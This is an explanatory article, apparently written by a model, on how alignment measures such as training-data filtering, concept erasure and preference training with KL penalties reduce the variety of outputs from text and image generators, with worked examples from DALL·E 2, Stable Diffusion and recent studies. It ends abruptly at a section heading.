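# Creative variety and output constraint in aligned text and image generators

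## What variety means in a generative model and how it is measured

A generative model is a program that produces new text or images after training on a large collection of existing ones. ChatGPT runs on text generators, while DALL·E and Midjourney turn written requests into pictures. Developers rarely release a model straight after its first training. They filter its data, train it towards answers that people prefer, teach it to decline dangerous requests, and screen what users type and what the model returns. Much of this work is called alignment, which means making a system behave as its developers and users intend. As a side effect, the aligned model often produces less varied work than the model it started from, even on subjects that nobody meant to restrict. The measured size of this loss depends heavily on the way variety is measured.

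### A model as a distribution over outputs

A text generator works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability for every text it can write. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes this as a tree in which each complete text is a path from the root. The paths include the answers of the polite assistant that users meet, as well as refusals, other personas and gibberish. An image generator likewise defines a distribution over pictures for each prompt, though the probability of any one picture is much harder to compute. A constraint here means anything that moves probability from some outputs to others.

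Developers shape the distribution in stages. They collect and filter data, then train a base model, which learns only to predict that data. All later training is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it moves towards outputs that people or judge models rate higher, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimization (DPO). Safety tuning, the part of post-training meant to stop the model from producing harmful content, usually uses these same methods. For the open model family Olmo 3, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) lists 6 trillion tokens for the main training of the base model. The reasoning variant was then trained on about 2.3 million example answers, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement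 learning.

Two more layers act on the finished model without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. One is sampling, the way the software draws from the distribution. Image generators have a sampling control called guidance, which makes a picture match its prompt more closely. The other layer is part of the product and consists of filters that block prompts or outputs and, in some products, software that rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches the generator.

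### Temperature, entropy and KL divergence

The best-known sampling control for text is temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a lower one favours the most likely tokens, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. Many systems add top-p sampling, which samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. These settings affect every measurement of variety. Karouzos and colleagues sampled all their models at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0, so their figures probably understate how varied the base model's output can be.

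Raising the temperature cannot easily restore variety when a model strongly favors a few outputs. If one token is 999 times as likely as its only rival at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 1.5 cuts the odds to about 100 to 1, a difference that would hardly show in ten samples. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Gwern Branwen's website, calls temperature useless after preference training because the distribution is "the same at all temperatures". Taken literally, that is too strong, since temperature does change the odds.

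Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For outputs with probabilities p, it is −Σ p log p, which is zero when one output is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret. Ecologists use it as an effective number of species. For a model, it is the number of equally common kinds of output that would have the same entropy.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution q and an old one p, it is Σ q log(q/p). This is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Preference training commonly includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model.

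### Exclusion and sharpening

Suppose a model, when asked for a short story, writes romances, mysteries, comedies and tragedies with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Its developers might ban tragedies, or they might train the model, without banning any genre, in a way that happens to cube each probability and rescale the results to sum to 1.

| Kind of story | Original | Tragedies banned | Probabilities cubed |
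|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Mystery | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Comedy | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Tragedy | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Effective number | 3.60 | 2.89 | 2.43 |

The ban is an exclusion, which removes a set of outputs and keeps the relative odds of the rest. Romances still outnumber mysteries four to three. Of all the distributions without tragedies, this one is also the closest to the original by KL divergence (0.11). Cubing is a sharpening, which removes no outputs but raises the odds of the most likely ones. Here the odds of romance against tragedy rise from 4 to 1 to 64 to 1. The KL divergence is larger (0.18), the effective number is lower, and comedies fall from one story in five to about one in twelve, although nobody objected to them. A temperature of one third would have the same effect if it acted on whole stories, but in practice it acts token by token,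 which makes its effect on whole stories harder to predict.

Sharpening and exclusion can look alike to a user who sees only the outputs. Someone who requests 100 stories from the sharpened model has a 37 percent chance of getting no tragedies, and could easily conclude that the developers had forbidden them. Real systems also combine the two. For instance, top-p sampling excludes rare tokens, and a temperature below 1 sharpens the choice among those that remain.

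Mode collapse is a severe concentration of a model's outputs on a few of the many acceptable ones. The term comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator in which one network makes pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. The first network can succeed by repeating a few convincing kinds of picture, losing most of the peaks, or modes, of the real distribution. A model can also keep every mode and still lose some variety. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, found that GANs covering all the labelled classes of a dataset could still be less varied than the dataset itself. Rios-Sialer notes that researchers have used the term "mode collapse" rather loosely for language models. The loss of variety is easy to overlook because each answer may look better than before, and the sameness appears only across many answers.

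### Variety among which outputs

Variety is measured within a set of outputs, and the choice of set can reverse the conclusion. A model that gives every user the same autumn poem and the same war poem shows no variety within either prompt, but its answers do vary across prompts. Another model may vary its answers to each prompt yet begin every email with the same courtesy, a habit that is visible only when answers to different prompts are compared. Variety can also be measured across models. Ten chatbots may each repeat themselves but differ from one another, or each give varied answers that draw on the same stock of ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports separate figures for the spread within each model, the spread between models' average answers, and the spread of all models' answers pooled together.

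Measured variety also depends on the unit being compared. A model may have many likely next words and still produce stories with the same plot. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in next-token predictions from variety among finished outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

### Measuring variety in text

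The simplest measures count word sequences. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and n-gram diversity is the number of distinct n-grams divided by the total number. Longer texts score lower because common words recur, so Karouzos and colleagues use a version that corrects for length. Neither version measures variety in meaning, which can fall while variety in wording rises. On WritingPrompts, a set of story prompts, their corrected score rose from 0.23 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 for the finished reasoning variant, while a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

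That second figure is a mean pairwise embedding distance. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles, and the measure averages one minus this similarity over all pairs of outputs. Because it is an average, a pool with one dominant idea and a few real alternatives can score the same as a pool of mild rephrasings, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out. The measure is also less sensitive when variety is already high. With k equally common and wholly dissimilar kinds of output, the average distance is roughly 1 − 1/k, so going from 2 kinds to 4 raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, while going from 20 to 40 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.975.

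Friedman and Dieng built the Vendi score to behave like an effective number instead. To compute it, one fills an n-by-n table with the similarity of every pair among n outputs, divides the table by n, and finds its eigenvalues, which describe how much of the whole lies along each independent direction of variation. The eigenvalues add up to one, like probabilities, and the score is the exponential of their entropy. It ranges from 1, when all outputs are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains that a score of v means the set is as diverse as v completely dissimilar samples. The ordinary effective number requires somebody to sort the outputs into kinds and know how common each is, and it treats any two kinds as equally different. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) presents Vendi scores as a way to avoid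 both limits. For the WritingPrompts stories, the score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, out of a possible 16. Karouzos and colleagues computed it from the same similarities as the mean distance, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. By a third measure, which uses a classifier to detect whether one text contradicts another, the finished model's stories still contradicted one another on balance.

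Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared 21 such measures. They used an older division of diversity into three components: how many kinds there are, how evenly the items are spread over them, and how different the kinds are from one another. (In the story example, the ban reduced the number of kinds and the cubing reduced evenness.) For each component, they built sequences of five datasets, each of 10,000 items, in which only that component changed, and checked whether each measure ranked the five correctly. Six measures came close to the right order for all three components on simulated vectors, but none did on sentences from Wikipedia. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, lost about half its correlation with the true order, and Su and colleagues advise against it. The Vendi score did better, and a measure called Graph Entropy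 did best. Individual results changed with the embedding model.

The ranking was based on ten thousand encyclopedia sentences and may not hold for sixteen stories written to one prompt. No measure responded to a single component alone, so researchers studying constraints cannot tell from a fall in one of these scores whether a model has lost some kinds of output altogether or only come to favour a few.

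Labels come closer to what people mean by different ideas. The benchmark *NoveltyBench* (2025) counts two outputs as different if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. Its developers collected human judgements on pairs of outputs and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier sorts a model's answers to a prompt into groups, and the score is the number of groups. The score does not reflect how evenly the answers are spread across groups, so nine romances and one mystery score 2, the same as five of each. Given one pair that people consider equivalent and one that they do not, the classifier ranks them correctly about 81 percent of the time, according to a figure Schaeffer and colleagues cite.

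Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and used a language model to label what each compared time to. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23, but 132 of the responses offered several metaphors, and among those that gave only one the number fell to 1.86. A value near 2 can come from two equally common ideas or from one dominant idea and many rare ones. Here one idea dominated, with 85 percent of the single-metaphor responses comparing time to a river. Language models used as judges tend to rate text more highly when it resembles their own, and their ratings shift with the wording of the instructions. Human labelling avoids these problems but is too slow for millions of answers.

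### Why a similarity score needs a baseline

Whether a cosine similarity of 0.8 is high depends on how similar non-repetitive answers usually are. Schaeffer and colleagues measured two possible baselines with the same embedding model. Answers to different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. Answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of those pairs exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity between answers to the same prompt comes from their shared topic, language, length and conversational tone, even when their ideas differ. Researchers disagree about where to set the threshold.

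The Vendi score has the same problem when it uses the same similarities. Sixteen answers in which every pair scores 0.7 have a Vendi score of about 3.9, even if they contain sixteen separate ideas. Comparing two models on identical prompts with the same embedding avoids most of this problem, because the floor is then roughly the same for both. Supporting a claim that models are narrower than people also requires human answers to the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from crowdworkers but abandoned the pilot because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

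### Images, quality and creativity

Measures for images more often compare the output with a reference set of real pictures. Fréchet Inception distance (FID) passes real and generated pictures through an image-recognition network, summarizes each set of resulting vectors by its average and spread, and computes the distance between the summaries. A lower distance is better, but a high one may mean either ugly pictures or too few kinds. Precision and recall separate these two problems. Precision measures quality as roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones. Recall measures variety as the share of real pictures that the generator's output covers. Both depend on the reference set. Good pictures of a kind missing from the set do not raise recall, and a generator that copied the whole set would score perfectly on both measures.

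Variety is only one part of creativity, which also requires quality and novelty. Random strings of letters, for example, are extremely varied but useless. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts diversity only among outputs that meet a quality threshold. *NoveltyBench* draws ten outputs per prompt. According to *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025), it gives no credit to an output that repeats an earlier idea and credits each new one with a quality rating from a reward model, a model trained to predict which outputs people would prefer. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) builds quality ratings into the Vendi score itself. All three methods compare a model's outputs with one another, so they don't show whether an idea is new to the world.

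Accounting for quality can change how a loss of variety should be interpreted. Karouzos and colleagues compared the variety of all answers with the variety of the correct ones alone. On IFEval, a test of following instructions about format, 83 percent of the fall in variety remained among correct answers. On the programming test HumanEval, less than 10 percent remained, so most of the loss measured with embeddings came from having fewer wrong answers, although a comparison of the programs' structure suggested more narrowing among correct ones. Stories have no answer key, so the researchers used a language model as judge, despite the weaknesses of such judges. It rated the finished models' less varied stories above the base model's in more than 97 percent of comparisons.

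## Removing unwanted material from the training data or from the finished model

Developers can constrain a generator by filtering its training data. A base model imitates that data, so removing a kind of picture or text should make it rare in the output. A perfect filter would affect little else, but real filters make mistakes that cluster on particular subjects, which then become rarer even though nobody objected to them. Developers can also edit the finished model so that it no longer depicts a chosen thing, a technique called concept erasure.

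### How a filter decides what to drop

A data filter is usually a classifier, a small model trained on examples that people have labelled. It scores every item in the collection from 0 to 1, roughly the estimated chance that the item is unwanted. The developers set a threshold and drop everything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more unwanted material but also removes more harmless items. Recall is the share of unwanted items that the filter catches, and precision is the share of dropped items that were unwanted.

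When unwanted material is rare, most of the items that even a fairly accurate filter drops are harmless. Suppose a collection holds a million pictures, 10,000 of them pornographic, and the filter catches 95 percent of those while wrongly flagging 4 percent of the rest. It drops 9,500 pornographic pictures and 39,600 harmless ones, so about four out of five dropped pictures are harmless.

That 4 percent is also an average, and the error rate varies by subject. A nudity classifier makes few mistakes about bridges and many about swimmers, wrestlers and medical drawings. If 70,000 of the harmless pictures show a lot of bare skin, and the filter drops half of those and one in 200 of the rest, it still wrongly removes 39,600 pictures in total. The whole collection shrinks by only 5 percent, but it loses half of its pictures of swimmers and similar subjects.

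Filtering the training data can also weaken a model's skills. A model needs many examples of bodies in unusual poses to draw them, and a nudity filter is especially likely to remove the pictures that show most clearly how limbs join a torso. A model trained without those pictures may draw clothed people badly too. This is plausible, but confirming it for a particular model requires comparing it with a second model trained the same way on unfiltered data.

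Developers of text models have often used a cruder tool, a blocklist of words. Instead of scoring pages against a threshold, it removes every page that contains a listed word, regardless of context, so a list aimed at pornography can also remove sex education or a support forum. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which was made by filtering one snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They examined the removed text and found that the blocklist had disproportionately excluded writing from and about minority individuals. Machine-generated text, such as the output of translation systems, remained in the corpus. The audit did not test the effect on model output, but there probably is one, since a base model can learn only from the text that remains.

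### DALL·E 2: filtering and reweighting

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes an image filter and its side effects in unusual detail. OpenAI wanted to remove graphic violence and sexual content from hundreds of millions of captioned internet pictures before training. For each category, its staff wrote a specification, gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples, and trained a classifier. They then improved the classifier by selecting more pictures for people to label.

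To find false alarms, the researchers set the threshold so low that the classifier flagged nearly all the unwanted pictures and many harmless ones, then had people label the flagged pictures. To find misses, they trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data, noted which unwanted pictures these versions tended to miss, and searched the whole collection for similar ones.

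For the final run, OpenAI chose a filter threshold that favoured recall over precision, reasoning that it is much easier to teach a model something new later than to make it forget something. The filters removed about 5 percent of the dataset, and according to OpenAI most of the removed pictures broke no rule.

OpenAI tested the effect of filtering on GLIDE, one of its earlier image generators. It trained two versions with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit or graphic content when asked for it, but it also produced fewer images of women. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version already tended to produce more men than women, and the filtered version produced men almost exclusively. OpenAI suggested that the data may show women in sexualized contexts more often, and that the classifiers may themselves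 be biased. The *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which covers the successor to DALL·E 2, gives the same two possible explanations.

To measure the skew on a larger scale, OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14 percent and that of "man" by 6 percent. OpenAI published no count of women in the generated pictures. The shift in the captions is fairly small. If the two words had started out equally common, "woman" would still make up about 48 percent of their combined uses after filtering. A change of that size cannot by itself turn a moderate majority of male executives into a near-total one. The filter may have removed far more women in some contexts than the average suggests, or the model may have exaggerated an imbalance in its data, but it is unclear from OpenAI's account which explanation is right.

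OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. In its example, a filter removes 50 percent of the cats and 75 percent of the dogs from a collection that is half cats and half dogs, so two thirds of the remaining pictures are of cats. Multiplying the training loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) by 2 for every dog picture has the same effect as showing each one twice, and restores the original balance.

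Real data doesn't come with a list of categories to rebalance, so OpenAI trained another classifier to predict whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. If the classifier gives a picture a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset, pictures like it are four times as common there, and it gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4.

This reweighting works only if the classifier is fairly crude. A perfect classifier would learn the filter's exact rule, so every surviving picture would get the same weight and nothing would be corrected. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that recognizes broad types of picture. A surviving photograph of a woman gets extra weight because it resembles photographs the filter removed.

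After further training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples OpenAI had found. With the captions weighted, the 14 percent reduction for the first word shrank to 1 percent, and the 6 percent reduction for the second became a 1 percent increase. The target was the unfiltered model, which already favoured male executives, so the method corrects only the bias that the filter added. It also can't restore content that the filter removed entirely. If the filter in the cats-and-dogs example had removed every picture of a swimming dog, doubling the weight of the remaining dog pictures would still leave the model with no examples of dogs swimming.

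A much larger removal, mostly of repeated pictures, did less harm. Earlier OpenAI models sometimes reproduced training pictures exactly. A search over 50,000 prompts found a few hundred cases, nearly all of them simple graphics with many near-copies in the data. OpenAI grouped similar-looking pictures and kept one from each group, removing almost a quarter of the dataset. Its staff worried about this because some near-copies differed in ways that mattered, such as pictures of the same clock showing different times. But when OpenAI compared two otherwise identical models, human evaluators slightly preferred the one trained on the reduced data, and the same search found no training pictures reproduced by that model. The share of data removed is evidently a poor guide to the damage, since an uneven loss of only 5 percent had changed which people the model drew.

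### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the looser filter of 2.1

Stability AI publishes the weights of its Stable Diffusion image generators, so anyone can download and run them. Version 2.0, released in November 2022, was trained on a filtered subset of LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion captioned pictures. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* lists two filters. The first used a pornography classifier to remove any picture with an estimated chance of being unsafe above about one in ten (a "punsafe" threshold of 0.1, which the card describes as conservative). The second kept only pictures with an aesthetic score of at least 4.5. This filter is unrelated to safety, but it also removes part of the distribution, namely pictures that the scoring model rates as unattractive.

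Users objected within days. Fortune (2022) reported that the new version made it harder to produce nudity or pictures of celebrities, and that requests for pictures "in the style of" particular artists no longer worked. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* quotes a moderator of a Discord group devoted to unrestricted generation, who argued that nobody blocks an artist's brush from drawing anything. Many users supposed that Stability AI had deleted artists' work from the data, but the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, denied this. According to Fortune, he attributed only the loss of nudity to data cleaning, and the other changes to the way the software encodes text. Version 2.0 did have a new text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers for the image network, so the artists' pictures could still have been in the data even though using their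 names in a prompt no longer reproduced their styles.

Stability AI acknowledged a side effect of the filter in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). The filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company said that pictures of architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes had improved. For version 2.1, it loosened the filter to reduce false positives. The *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, is adapted from Stability AI's original and gives the new threshold as 0.98.

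| | Version 2.0 (base) | Version 2.1 (base) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for dropping a picture | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Training | 1.4 million steps from scratch | 220,000 further steps from 2.0 |
| A picture scored 0.5 | dropped | kept |

The threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.98, nearly the full width of the scale, so the filter went from dropping pictures on slight suspicion to dropping them only when the classifier was almost certain. Version 2.1 had done only about 14 percent of its training steps on the looser selection. Stability AI claimed better anatomy, better hands and a wider range of art styles, but its announcement contains no measurements. The company also said that version 2.1 had more data and more training, so the improvement cannot be credited to the threshold alone. The firmest evidence here is the company's own statement that a filter aimed at pornography had removed a great many ordinary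 pictures of people.

### Stable Diffusion 3 Medium: a suspected cause

In June 2024 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and users soon posted many of its pictures of mangled hands and misassembled bodies on forums. Its pictures of people lying on grass became the best-known failures. According to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*, some users blamed the removal of adult content that earlier models had been trained on. Experience with version 2.0 made this explanation seem plausible. Techzine also reported that most people suspected a filter, though it called this speculation.

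Nobody has shown that filtering the training data caused the failures of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The Decoder reported weaknesses with certain poses and with words that rarely occur in the training data. Excessive filtering could make a pose rare, but the collection may also never have held many examples of it. Stability AI had said that the model beat the earlier SDXL on variety and overall quality in internal tests, which suggests that those tests included few of the prompts on which it later failed. In *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5*, published in October 2024, the company conceded that the release "didn't fully meet our standards", but it named no cause and did not mention filtering. It changed both the architecture and the training methods for the Medium version of 3.5, so better results from that version would not show what had caused the earlier failures.

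In the same announcement, Stability AI made a rare statement of intent about variety. It wrote that version 3.5 may give more varied pictures for the same prompt, and that this was deliberate because it helps to preserve a broader range of knowledge and styles. As a result, it said, vague prompts might produce less predictable pictures of uneven aesthetic quality.

### Matched models with different doses of unsafe data

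Comparing Stable Diffusion releases cannot isolate the effect of filtering the training data, because too much else changed between versions. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained the same image generator, with 1.2 billion parameters in its image network, changing only the training pictures. A safety classifier had flagged 96,000 of their 7.94 million pictures, or 1.2 percent, for content such as violence, nudity, weapons or self-harm. They trained one version on the full collection, one without the flagged pictures, and others with the flagged pictures duplicated until they made up 5 or 9.6 percent of the training set. They then tested each model on 10,000 prompts, 1,000 of them harmless and 9,000 written to provoke unsafe pictures.

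| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe share of generated pictures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Unsafe output rises with the amount of unsafe training material and then levels off, but it depends more on the share of unsafe pictures than on their number. When the researchers put the same 96,000 pictures into a collection of one million, where they made up 9.6 percent, unsafe output rose to 26.2 percent. Training for twice as long on a fixed share of 0.6 percent hardly changed the result (18.4 percent against 18.8). A developer who removes a given fraction of the unsafe material can therefore expect about the same benefit at one million pictures as at eight million, at least with this model.

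On harmless prompts, about 1 percent of every model's pictures were unsafe, whatever its training data. OpenAI had justified its filter partly by the risk that innocent requests would produce explicit pictures. In this experiment, filtering reduced unsafe pictures only when the prompts sought unsafe content.

Filtering the training data also has a limited effect. Friedrich and colleagues describe the rise from 1.2 percent unsafe pictures in the data to 20.6 percent in the output as a 17-fold amplification, but this overstates the effect of the flagged pictures. A model trained without them still produced 16.6 percent unsafe pictures, so they account for only about 4 points. A far stricter filter, which discarded every picture that any of four classifiers flagged, removed about twelve times as many pictures, or 14.7 percent of the collection, and lowered the unsafe share only to 13.6 percent.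 The source of the pictures mattered more. The main collection consisted of images made by other generators, and when the researchers trained on 1.5 million real pictures from the web instead, again without flagged ones, the unsafe share was 23.1 percent.

Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality, as measured by FID, a score for how well pictures match their prompts, and a model of human preferences. This is good evidence that removing about 1 percent of a collection need not make a generator worse on average, but weaker evidence about variety. They computed these scores on captions of everyday photographs, and the average could stay the same even if a model stopped producing dancers or female executives. OpenAI's filter removed a share about four times as large, and the harm OpenAI found was in particular subjects, where a general quality score would probably not have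 revealed it.

### Concept erasure

Retraining a large generator to remove one subject is expensive. Concept erasure instead fine-tunes the finished model to suppress the unwanted concept.

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start with random noise and remove it in many small steps. At each step, a network predicts the noise, guided by the prompt. In a common form of erasure, engineers copy the model and train only the copy. For prompts that name the unwanted thing, such as a nude figure, they train the copy to make the prediction that the original makes for a substitute, such as a clothed figure. They also train it to keep matching the original on a list of unrelated prompts. After training, a prompt for the unwanted thing still produces an image, but the image shows the substitute.

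Erasure shifts the lost probability to one kind of output, whereas a ban leaves the relative odds of all other outputs unchanged. If every request for a particular painter now returns a generic oil painting, the model produces more generic oil paintings than before.

Removing a concept can also damage related concepts because they use some of the same parts of the model. Similar words reach the network as similar vectors, so an edit that changes the response to one painter's name will tend to change the response to others of the same school. The list of protected prompts protects only the concepts on it or close to it. A fair evaluation therefore has to test paraphrases of the target, to check that it is gone, and closely related concepts, to check that they survive, because a general quality score would not measure either.

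A simpler edit in *No Safe Dose* shows how hard it can be to find what to erase. Friedrich and colleagues identified a direction in the prompt vectors that corresponded to unsafe content and removed that component from every prompt, but the unsafe share did not fall (15.6 percent before, 16.8 percent after). Replacing the whole text encoder with one trained for safety lowered the floor from 16.6 to 9.6 percent. The researchers concluded that much of the remaining ability lies in the image network itself, which can combine elements it learned from acceptable pictures. An edit that stopped such combinations would have to weaken those elements, which harmless pictures also need.

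### What filtering prevents

The argument for accepting these drawbacks is strongest for models whose weights are public. A company that runs its generator on its own servers can block prompts and outputs. Someone who has downloaded the weights can turn such filters off, but cannot as easily add knowledge the model never learned.

A developer cannot recall a published model. The Partnership on AI (2024), a coalition of companies and civil-society groups, published a case study of child sexual abuse material made with generative models. It identified Stable Diffusion 1.5, which predates the strict filter, as the base model still most popular with offenders. The Stanford Internet Observatory reported abuse images in LAION-5B, then urged people who had built training sets from the collection to delete them or have them cleaned. It also asked legitimate platforms to stop offering an older version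 of Stable Diffusion for download. Fortune (2023) noted in its report on those demands that cleaning the data after the fact is difficult.

Removing only the illegal pictures would not be enough, because a generator can combine things it has only seen separately. Mostaque defended the version 2.0 filter on these grounds. According to The Decoder, he said that none of his critics could explain why anyone should publish a model trained on both sexual content and pictures of children. One of the two has to be removed, and a filter broad enough to remove all sexual content will also remove a good deal of art and ordinary photography, which is the breadth users complained about.

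Later training can undo part of the protection. Mostaque pointed out that users could fine-tune version 2.0 on sexual content, and the Partnership on AI describes models that offenders have fine-tuned on abuse material. Fine-tuning can also weaken the protection by accident. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their cleanest model on a small set of real, safe pictures, its unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points, about twice the reduction achieved by removing the flagged pictures.

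## How training on human preferences concentrates a model's output

Preference training changes how often a model writes each of the many acceptable answers it can already produce. It excludes nothing outright, but it can make a slightly preferred answer so much more likely that users hardly ever see the others. Part of this effect follows from the training objective and would occur even with perfect data. Another part may come from the tastes of the people who rate the answers.

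### The objective and its solution

In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to assign scores that account for their choices. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability exp(a)/(exp(a) + exp(b)), where a and b are the two rewards. Raters are therefore expected to split evenly when the rewards are equal, and about 55 percent are expected to prefer the answer with the higher reward when the gap is 0.2.

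Developers then train the generator to earn high rewards without moving too far from a reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT. For a single prompt, training tries to maximize

E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the answers y that the tuned model π writes. The second is the KL penalty, and the coefficient β sets its weight. Without the penalty, the model could drift into odd text that happens to score well. Exactly one distribution maximizes this objective:

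π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and this distribution, so it is highest when the two are identical and the divergence is zero. Training therefore amounts to matching a target distribution. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, with common settings, the target itself often lacks variety.

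The constant Z cancels when two answers are compared, so their odds in the tuned model are their odds in the reference model multiplied by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward. A gap of 0.2 corresponds to a 55 to 45 split among raters. With a β of 0.1, that gap raises the better answer's odds about 7-fold. With a β of 0.01, it raises them about 500 million-fold, which turns the raters' slight preference into near-certainty in the output. Only the ratio of the gap to β matters, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common choice for β, and at that value a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10 to the power 43.

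Real training runs stop long before they reach such odds, so the formula describes the direction of training more accurately than it predicts the finished model.

Even this target has not collapsed by a strict definition. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer that is possible under the reference model keeps some probability. The proof is sound, but in practice a model will almost never produce an answer with odds of one in 500 million.

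When two answers earn the same reward, however, the odds between them stay as they were in the reference model. Suppose a mathematics problem has two correct methods, the reference model uses the first 99 times as often as the second, and the reward is 1 for any correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Both methods become more common as wrong answers disappear, but the odds between them remain 99 to 1 because the factor exp(R/β) is the same for both. Lowering β lets the model move further from the reference, but it does not change these odds.

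When the reference model favours one good answer and the reward favours another, β determines which one the trained model favours. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the reference model made one answer about 6.7 times as likely as another, but the rarer answer had a reward of 1.0 and the more common one 0.75. The formula makes the two equally likely at a β of about 0.13, with the more common answer dominating above that value and the higher-reward answer below it. A developer could in principle tune β to balance two particular answers, but the same setting will not generally balance a third answer or the good answers to other prompts.

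### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the tuned model's outputs, while forward KL averages over the reference model's. A language model can represent many modes, or peaks, at once, so either divergence can in principle lead it to the target, and variety depends on the target's shape. The common rule of thumb that reverse KL finds one mode and forward KL covers them all comes from problems such as fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks. There, reverse KL places the curve on one peak, and forward KL stretches it across both. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this happens because one bell curve cannot fit two peaks.

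A forward KL penalty gives a different target, β · π_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Two answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so they keep their relative odds from the reference model, as before. When rewards differ, lowering β brings Λ closer to the highest reward, and the best answer again takes most of the probability. The table shows the results of both formulas for a case with only two possible answers, which are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.8.

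| β | Odds of the better answer, reverse KL | Odds of the better answer, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 4.2 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 485 million to 1 | 40 to 1 |
| 0.001 | about 10^87 to 1 | 400 to 1 |

At low β, forward KL greatly reduces the concentration but does not eliminate it. At odds of 40 to 1, someone who samples a few dozen times will probably see the second answer. This lends some support to *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), which argues that researchers have neglected other divergences as a way to counter the loss of variety.

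*Beyond Mode Collapse* also attributes mode collapse to reverse KL. Its remedy is to build a new target distribution over a group of sampled answers and approximate forward KL minimization towards it, rather than add a forward KL penalty towards the reference model. This changes the target as well as the divergence, so it is compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis.

### MARA: raising the reward of unusual good answers

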